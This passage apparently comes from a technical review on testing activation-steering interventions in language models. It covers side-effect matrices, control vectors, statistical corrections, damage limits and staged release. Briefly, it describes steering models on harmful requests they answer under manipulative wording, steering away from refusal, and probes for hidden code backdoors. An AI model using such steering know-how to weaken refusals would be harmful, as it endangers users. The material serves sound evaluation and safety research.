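The average slope Mᵢⱼ measures how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j. For example, if the empathy score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 as the steering strength goes from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.1. Ong and colleagues arrange these slopes in a "cross-effect matrix", which took about 128,000 answers per model to compute.

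Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, which is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the side effects.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering towards initiative, for instance, also produced more examples and fewer minimal answers, so much of the matrix reflects how much the model elaborates. This matters for repairs such as COMPASS, which works largely by getting the model to write out its reasoning. Length explained at most 19% of the variation, however, so it doesn't fully account for the effect.

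The effects were often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When steering towards each behaviour in a pair significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This is a problem for the common shortcut of assuming that similar steering vectors have similar effects. The similarity of two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict when the first vector increases the second's behaviour but the second reduces the first's. On behaviours held out from the fit, the best similarity measure for each model explained at most 23% of the variation. Similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals, so a vector that looks unrelated to refusal may still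 change what the model refuses.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix from ordinary, unsteered text. Their forecast for the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector, rⱼ is a probe that reads behaviour j at a later layer, and W is a matrix trained to predict the later layer's activations from the earlier one's. If W vᵢ is (2, 1) and rⱼ is (1, −3), the forecast is 2 − 3 = −1, so steering towards i should suppress j. Swapping the behaviours means using a different vector and a different probe, so the forecast can be asymmetric too.

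For behaviours whose measured effects were withheld, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity between vectors. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect forecast would have reached only 0.79 to 0.91. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlation was 0.16 to 0.30.

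The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of an effect. For the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But plain similarity was right 67% to 75% of the time on its own largest predictions (66% for the smaller Gemma model), and none of the differences between the two methods was statistically clear.

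Predicting the size of an effect was harder. The 10% of effects predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of those that were actually in the largest 10%. Predictions based on which behaviours tend to react to steering were more accurate, but they require measurements from other steering vectors.

A forecast can therefore suggest extra behaviours to test, but a reassuring forecast doesn't justify skipping a test. The 67 behaviours are mostly habits and styles, and none is a direct measure of whether an answer is correct, so someone repairing a reasoning failure still has to measure accuracy on other tasks.

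### Which abilities to test

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends measuring the target behaviour at a range of steering strengths, the behaviours that should stay the same, and any general loss of ability. It is hard to choose what to test beyond the target behaviour, because preserving performance on a few standard benchmarks doesn't ensure that other abilities and behaviours stay the same.

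Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from behaviours such as flattery and refusal, at strengths chosen to keep losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K still fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 settings, so a minority of settings may account for most of the average fall.

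A repair needs a broader set of tests:

| What to test | Why |
|---|---|
| Tasks where the suppressed pattern gives the right answer | A repair for decimals may put software versions in the wrong order |
| Maths and code with written working | Multiple-choice tests can miss errors that build up over many steps |
| Factual questions | Steering for syllogisms did more harm to factual subjects |
| Instructions about format and length | Steering can change how much the model writes |
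| Harmful and harmless requests | Similarity between vectors doesn't predict changes in refusal |
| Open-ended writing | The text may drift off topic, become less fluent or never end |

When Raj generated free text with Llama 3.1 8B, 12 of the model's sets of responses contained at least one that hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. These cases arose when he steered the model away from refusal or towards hallucination. A test that only measures which of two options the model chooses would not have revealed them.

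### Which inputs and strengths to use

The test inputs should resemble those the system will receive, including inputs in other languages if users write in them. They should also include the original wordings of the repaired task. If a gate controls the steering, it should run during every test, and testers should record how often it switches steering on for each type of input.

Tests for side effects should steer the same tokens that will be steered in use. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) tested several methods on MMLU. When steering acted on all tokens instead of only the last token of the prompt, the output of the rival methods, at their best settings, degenerated into what looked like fragments of web addresses. A test that steers only the last prompt token would therefore be poor evidence about a system that steers throughout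 its answer.

The steering strengths tested should include zero, the planned setting, about half that setting and at least one higher value. Dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations makes strengths easier to compare across layers or models. For example, adding a vector of length 4 to activations of length 80 gives a relative strength of 5%. In Raj's experiments, the rise in perplexity followed this ratio closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

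Testing steering beyond the planned strength shows how close that strength is to causing serious damage. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) doubled its usual maximum strength to see when accuracy on 2,000 MMLU questions would start to fall. Within the usual range, none of its 11 models lost more than 2.25 points. Testing a few strengths is better than testing two, because weak steering can improve an ability that stronger steering damages. Yang and colleagues saw this on MMLU, where reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. A random vector of the same length is again a useful control.

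Each test also needs enough questions to detect a small loss. Suppose steering changes 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 3 percentage points. With 64 questions, the standard error of the measured change is about 3.3 points, which is larger than the loss. With 500 questions it is about 1.2 points, so the loss would usually be detectable.

### How an average can hide a large loss

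If steering leaves ten abilities unchanged and cuts the eleventh by 33 points out of 100, the average loss is only 3 points. Gains in other abilities can hide a loss completely. If ten abilities improve by 2 points each and the eleventh falls by 20, the average doesn't change.

SteerScope's composite has the same weakness, so Yang and colleagues also compare the individual metrics. These ranked the methods differently. In particular, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others, so a method chosen for its low average could still refuse far too many ordinary requests.

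Evaluations of steering should report each ability separately, along with the largest loss and its uncertainty. They should also separate results by language and steering strength, since an average dominated by English can hide a loss in Korean. But the largest of many measured losses is partly due to chance. If an operator tests 20 abilities that steering doesn't affect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average one will appear to have changed. Retesting the abilities with the worst results on new questions helps separate real losses from chance.

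## Tests to pass before relying on an intervention

An intervention can look successful because its developers picked the luckiest of many settings, compared it with a weak alternative, or disturbed the model in a way that any vector of the same size would have. No single test rules out all of these. It makes sense to start with the tests that cost least:

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Write down the claim in advance | Redefining success after seeing the results |
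| Confirm the chosen settings on new questions | A setting that won by luck |
| Compare with cheap rivals at equal cost | A gain that a prompt or a second attempt would also bring |
| Compare with control directions | A gain from disturbing the model in general |
| Put an upper limit on damage | Harm too rare to show up in a small test |
| Try unfamiliar inputs | A repair that works only on the examples it came from |
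| Measure the targeted internal quantity | A gain with some other cause |

### Stating the claim

A testable claim specifies the model version, the task, the kinds of rewording, the alternative method the intervention must outperform and the smallest worthwhile gain. For example, a team might predict that steering Qwen2.5-7B at one fixed layer and strength will raise its accuracy on reworded GSM8K problems at least 3 percentage points above what the best short prompt achieves, and lower its accuracy on the original problems by at most 1 point. If the team writes this down before testing, it can't later switch to whichever benchmark happened to improve.

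*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) recommends dividing a claim of successful steering into parts that can fail separately. For example, in its own results on 1,024 new questions, steering Qwen3-14B towards factual answers widened the right option's lead over the wrong one but didn't reliably change which option the model picked.

The plan should also say when to stop. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) is a set of tests for internal measurements that guide interventions. Before changing Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli required it to get 95% of a copying task right. It reached 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped the run and wrote new rules for selecting prompts before starting again.

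### Choosing settings and confirming them

If a team tests 20 combinations of layer and strength, none of which has any effect, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Combinations tested on the same questions tend to succeed or fail together, which usually lowers this chance but doesn't eliminate it.

Choosing the setting with the highest score also exaggerates the gain. Suppose 20 independent settings are useless, but each changes 8% of the answers to 200 questions at random, half of them for the better and half for the worse. The standard error of each setting's net change is √(0.08/200), or 2 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 3.7 points on average.

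*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes two corrections based on the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the setting did nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 settings would need a p-value below 0.25%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false successes but limits their expected share of the accepted settings. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%, then accepts every setting up to the last one that passes.

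The second correction suits searches through thousands of internal features. Testing 16,384 irrelevant features at the 5% level would produce about 819 false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, and selects 129 features.

A feature that passes a correction for multiple comparisons may still not be useful for steering. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with medical hazards after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction that limited the false discovery rate to 5%. On average, no more than about 185 of these associations should be false. Yet steering with the top 20 features changed no verdicts.

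*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. For language models, the paper recommends a further control, running the same analysis on a network with random weights, because a diagnosis that also appears there is weak evidence about what the trained model learned. A probe of one such random network could predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

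The most direct protection against lucky settings is to test them on a fresh set of questions. Raj used one set to build each vector, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third to confirm the choice, and never searched again after a failure on the third set. Across the 109 different interventions this produced, the probability of the intended option rose by an average of 12.5 points on the second set and 12.4 on the third, so luck in choosing the settings had exaggerated the gain very little.

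If a question appears in several wordings, all of them should go into the same set, either tuning or confirmation. Otherwise, some of the confirmation questions will be rewordings of ones the team has already used for tuning.

### Accurate estimates and poor choices

A team that chooses settings by a convenient internal measure, such as the average change in the right answer's score, can pick the wrong setting even if the measure is accurate. Erramilli showed this with GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model has to supply one of two names. The aim was to disable some of 13 attention heads so that the right name's lead fell by a fixed amount. One method predicted the effect of each combination by adding up the effects of the individual heads. Another also allowed for interactions between groups of heads, which cut the average prediction error from 0.486 to 0.395.

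The better predictions barely improved the choices. On individual prompts, the combinations chosen by the first method missed the target by 1.016 on average, and those chosen by the second missed it by 1.015. This is because combinations with the same average effect can vary by different amounts between prompts. If the target is 1, a combination that reduces the lead by 1 on every prompt always meets it, while one that reduces the lead by 0 on half of the prompts and by 2 on the others has the same average effect but misses by 1 every time.

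Erramilli then trained a method to predict the average miss. With a target of 1, its choices missed by 0.891, compared with 1.093 for a method that predicted average effects from the same information. Disabling nothing would have missed by 1. With a target of 0.5, the new method's choices still beat those based on average effects, but they missed by 46% more than disabling nothing did.

A search for steering settings should always include a strength of zero and rank the settings by the result the operator cares about, usually the number of answers repaired minus the number damaged.

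### Cheap rivals at equal cost

The main alternatives to an intervention are a better prompt, written reasoning, a majority vote over several answers, and fine-tuning, and they can be hard to beat. A majority vote helped on medical exam questions where no steering setting reliably helped, and asking Llama to show brief working would probably produce most of the gain it got from COMPASS.

A fair comparison should include the cost of everything needed to produce an answer, such as extra tokens, a gate or a second model. If an intervention doubles the computation, the alternative may also use twice as much, perhaps to make a second attempt. Fine-tuning has a large initial cost but may add nothing per answer. If it costs $1,000 and steering adds a tenth of a cent to each answer, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after a million answers. Researchers should also put equal effort into each method, so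 a team that tries 20 steering settings should try about 20 prompts.

Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*. Their method, CauTrace, uses probes to track seven functions while a model answers, such as recalling knowledge, settling on an answer and checking it. If these functions look unusually poorly coordinated, CauTrace prompts the model to answer again, with instructions to rebuild the support for its answer, check the rules, propose an answer and verify it.

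They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 200 held-out pairs of reasoning prompts. Each pair had a clean version and a misleading one, which might contain a false premise or a wrong calculation. The results on the misleading versions were:

| | Success after repair | Failure after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Success before | 47 | 1 |
| Failure before | 11 | 141 |

McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, uses only the 12 prompts where the outcome changed. If the repair had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to be for the better or for the worse, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, of which 1 has no heads and 12 have exactly one. The chance of at most one change for the worse is therefore 13/4,096, or 0.32%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.63%.

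Pairing makes a large difference. Treating the 152 failures before and 142 after as results from two separate groups of prompts would give a p-value of about 26%. Ding and colleagues tried four kinds of second attempt, but this one almost certainly helped, because its p-value is still only 2.5% after a Bonferroni correction.

Whether the internal diagnosis helped is another matter. The rivals reviewed the same flagged answers with the same budget:

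| Second attempt | Failures on misleading prompts | Right answers on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 26.0% |
| CauTrace repair | 71.0% | 31.0% |
| Generic review | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| Repair matched to the diagnosed failure | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Repair for a different failure | 73.5% | 30.5% |

CauTrace's failure rate on the misleading prompts was one percentage point lower than a generic review's, and its accuracy on the clean prompts was also one point lower. The p-value for the difference in failure rates was 0.727, which is what McNemar's test gives if the two methods differed on only eight prompts, with CauTrace ahead on five and the generic review on three. A repair matched to the diagnosed failure also did hardly better than a deliberately mismatched one. On this evidence, an operator could simply ask the model to review its answer instead of using CauTrace.

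CauTrace may still have an advantage too small to detect with 200 pairs. If the two methods again differed on 4% of prompts, detecting a real advantage of one point with 80% probability would take about 3,100 pairs. The comparison also doesn't test how CauTrace selects answers to review, because every version reviewed the same answers. Testing that would require comparing its selection with the same number of answers chosen at random.

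### Control directions

A random vector may repair some answers just by disturbing the model, so the intended vector has to do better. Several controls are useful because each keeps something different about the original:

| Control | What it keeps | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length (norm-matched) | The size of the change to the activation | An effect of size alone |
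| Random vector matched on off-target change | The disruption of unrelated text | An effect of general disruption |
| Vector from shuffled labels | The examples and the method | An effect that doesn't depend on the labels |
| Reversed vector | The line along which the activation moves | A gain from pushing either way |

The off-target change is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over unrelated prompts. If p(t) is the probability of token t without steering and q(t) is its probability with steering, then

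KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. If a random vector produces a KL divergence of 0.025 and the intended vector produces 0.1 at the same strength, doubling the random vector's strength will make the two divergences approximately equal. Matching the vectors by KL divergence is fairer than matching them by length, because two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts.

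Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with 20 norm-matched vectors, 20 with shuffled labels and 20 matched on KL divergence. All three kinds had average gains close to zero, but random vectors with large effects in opposite directions would also average out to zero, so the spread is more informative. The intended vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched vectors in 96% of cases, of the KL-matched ones in 84%, and of the shuffled ones in 72%.

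The number of controls also limits how strong the evidence can be. A vector that beats all 20 random ones has a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%, because it would come first that often by luck. Luo and colleagues used 320 vectors of each kind in their main test because 100 would have been too few to meet their 1% threshold after correcting for three kinds of control.

In that test, on Qwen3-14B, random vectors matched on KL divergence had on average 26.5% of the intended vector's effect. None of the 320 random vectors reached its full effect, but 4 of the 320 shuffled vectors exceeded it.

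The shuffled vectors are a harder control partly because many of them resemble the intended one. Suppose four pairs of examples all differ by (1, 0), so the intended vector is (1, 0). Shuffling the labels reverses some of the differences. If it reverses one of the four, the average is (0.5, 0), and rescaling that to the intended vector's length gives (1, 0) again. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because rescaling brings whatever is left after the cancellation back to full length.

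In Luo and colleagues' data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the intended vector, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8. Because those four point in almost the same direction as the intended vector, their better results are only weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities along with the result.

In the same study, vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 had 73% of the full effect. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's only direction for a behaviour. This matters more to a researcher who wants to explain the failure than to an operator who only needs correct answers.

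### An upper limit on damage

Steering with the hazard features in the triage study damaged none of the 65 original detections, but the true damage rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is d, the chance of seeing no damage in n cases is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is 5% when d is about 3/n. For 65 cases, the upper limit is therefore 4.6%. Basu and colleagues report 5.6% because they use a two-sided interval, which is stricter.

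By the 3/n rule, showing that the damage rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no damage, or about 475 if one is damaged. Only questions the model originally got right count towards these totals. Even a 1% damage rate may be too high, since at 80% accuracy it cancels out a 4% repair rate.

Raj instead limited the loss on three broad multiple-choice benchmarks. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on every benchmark. The search chose the strongest acceptable effect for each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, and could choose no steering at all. Each choice then had to keep both its effect and its limit on new questions:

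| Allowed loss | Combinations with steering | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 interventions kept their effect, so nearly all the failures came from the limit on losses. Some of these failures may be due to noise, as Raj acknowledges. Two of the benchmarks had 1,500 new questions each. If steering changed 2% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. The confidence interval would then extend to about −1 point even though accuracy had not changed. A team that wants to enforce a 1-point limit therefore needs several thousand questions per ability.

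A limit also protects only the abilities it covers, which is why accuracy on GSM8K could still fall under Raj's 3-point limit.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Testing an intervention on new questions of the same kind can confirm its settings, but it can't show whether the intervention works on other kinds. For brittle performance, the natural test is to leave a whole type of edit out of the data used to build the intervention, then test on that type. A vector built from questions with changed names should be tested on questions with changed numbers, and one built from short problems should be tested on long ones. A vector that fails may still be useful, but claims about it should be limited to the edits on which it works.

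The test inputs should include cases where the opposite response is correct. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong about the fact and one in which the user was right. They steered two models and scored each in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three of the four when the user was right, as one would expect if the models had become more likely to disagree with any user.

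Raj built vectors for flattery from questions about one subject and tested them on another. When there was a clear gain on the original subject, typically a little under half of it carried over to the new one. Vectors that changed how often models chose invented facts in a two-way choice had no consistent effect on free-text answers. Applying them in either direction raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A team whose users will read free text should therefore test the intervention on free text.

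### Whether the targeted quantity explains the gain

An intervention that targets an internal quantity, such as a signal for validity, should change that quantity, and that change should account for the improvement in performance. Measuring the quantity along the steering vector at the steered layer can't show whether it changed, because adding a vector always moves the activation along that vector. A separately trained probe at a later layer gives a better measurement.

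Researchers can measure how much of the gain depends on the quantity by steering the model and resetting the quantity to its unsteered value at the later layer. If steering raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, but only to 76% with the reset, then 2 of the 8 points depend on the quantity as measured at that layer. Resetting a random direction in the same way is a useful control, since the reset itself may do some harm.

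A small steering test by Ding and colleagues shows why a change in the quantity isn't enough. They selected 12 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused in a plain version but answered in a manipulative one. A vector meant to strengthen rule-following and checking moved the internal measures of both in the intended direction and reduced the failures from 12 to 8. But a reversed vector, which moved both measures the other way, also reduced the failures to 8, as did a random vector. The changes in the measures therefore don't explain the improvement.

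The probe may also be inaccurate. Erramilli analyses steering that repeatedly adjusts an activation until a probe's reading reaches its target. Suppose the probe initially reads 0.2 too low, and each adjustment moves the real quantity 10% further than it moves the reading. If the reading starts 1 unit below the target, the real quantity starts 0.8 below it and moves by 1.1, so it ends 0.3 above the target when the reading is exactly on target.

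*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) examines a related error, in which a probe responds to a mixture of the target and an unrelated property. Steering with such a probe can improve the target but also shift the other property, so a few properties that should stay the same are worth measuring too.

### Matching the tests to the stakes

Not every experiment needs all of this. The demands should grow with the harm that a wrong answer can do and with how hard it is for users to notice one:

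| Use | Evidence to require | Limit on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | New questions, a good prompt and control directions | Report the repaired and damaged answers |
| Tool whose users can check the answers | Also rivals at equal cost, unfamiliar inputs and tests of other abilities | Below the break-even rate, including the uncertainty |
| Clinical use | Also a test on the clinic's own cases, with separate results for each type of emergency | Set by clinicians, perhaps 1% or lower for detected emergencies |

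The need to measure the targeted quantity depends more on the claim being made than on the stakes. A researcher who claims that an intervention works by correcting a particular mechanism needs this measurement even for a demonstration. An operator can skip this measurement if the intervention passes the other tests, though knowing why it works makes it easier to predict where it will fail.

Testing against a 1% limit requires many messages when emergencies are rare. In the triage study, 6% of the real patient messages contained hazards. At that rate, a clinic whose model detects 73% of hazards would need about 6,800 messages to find 300 hazards that the model already detects. The clinic would also need to check the benign messages for new false alarms. Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, rather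 than assume they do because a model's internals can be inspected.

### Release, an off switch and retesting

Even a thorough test can miss inputs that turn up in use. A cautious release therefore begins by running the modified model alongside the original and showing users only the original's answers. If the intervention changes 5% of the answers to 10,000 questions, reviewers need to grade only those 500 pairs, because the other answers got neither better nor worse. Reviewers should not know which model gave which answer. The operator can then give the modified model to a small random share of users, and expand that share if the results remain good.

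The operator needs a quick way back to the original model. Turning steering off mid-conversation leaves behind the text and stored activations that the model produced under steering. The off switch should discard the stored activations and recompute them without steering, or start a new conversation if the earlier text is suspect. If the intervention is retraining, the operator needs to keep a copy of the old weights. It also helps to decide in advance what will trigger a return to the original model, such as one confirmed case of serious harm or a damage rate above the limit.

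Regular checks raise the problem of multiple tests again. An operator who tests for damage every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the intervention is harmless. This false alarm rate may be acceptable if turning the intervention off would do little harm and missed damage could be serious. Otherwise, a stricter weekly threshold is better.

Any update to the model requires new tests, because the activations may no longer mean the same thing. Erramilli found this with probes that look for hidden backdoors in code. The best probe for Qwen2.5-7B read activations from a prompt that contained only the problem and the code, while the best one for Qwen3.5-9B used a prompt that also asked for a verdict. Using the older model's prompt with Qwen3.5-9B would have raised the average number of missed backdoors from 2.0 to 6.6. A new prompt template is also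 a reason to retest.

The first test after an update should be of the new model without the intervention, since the original failure may have disappeared. Even if some failures remain, a more accurate model may no longer benefit from the repair. On the misleading prompts, CauTrace's second attempt repaired 7.2% of the failures and damaged 2.1% of the successes, a clear gain for a model that succeeded only 24% of the time. At the same rates, a model that succeeded 80% of the time would lose about 0.2 percentage points.
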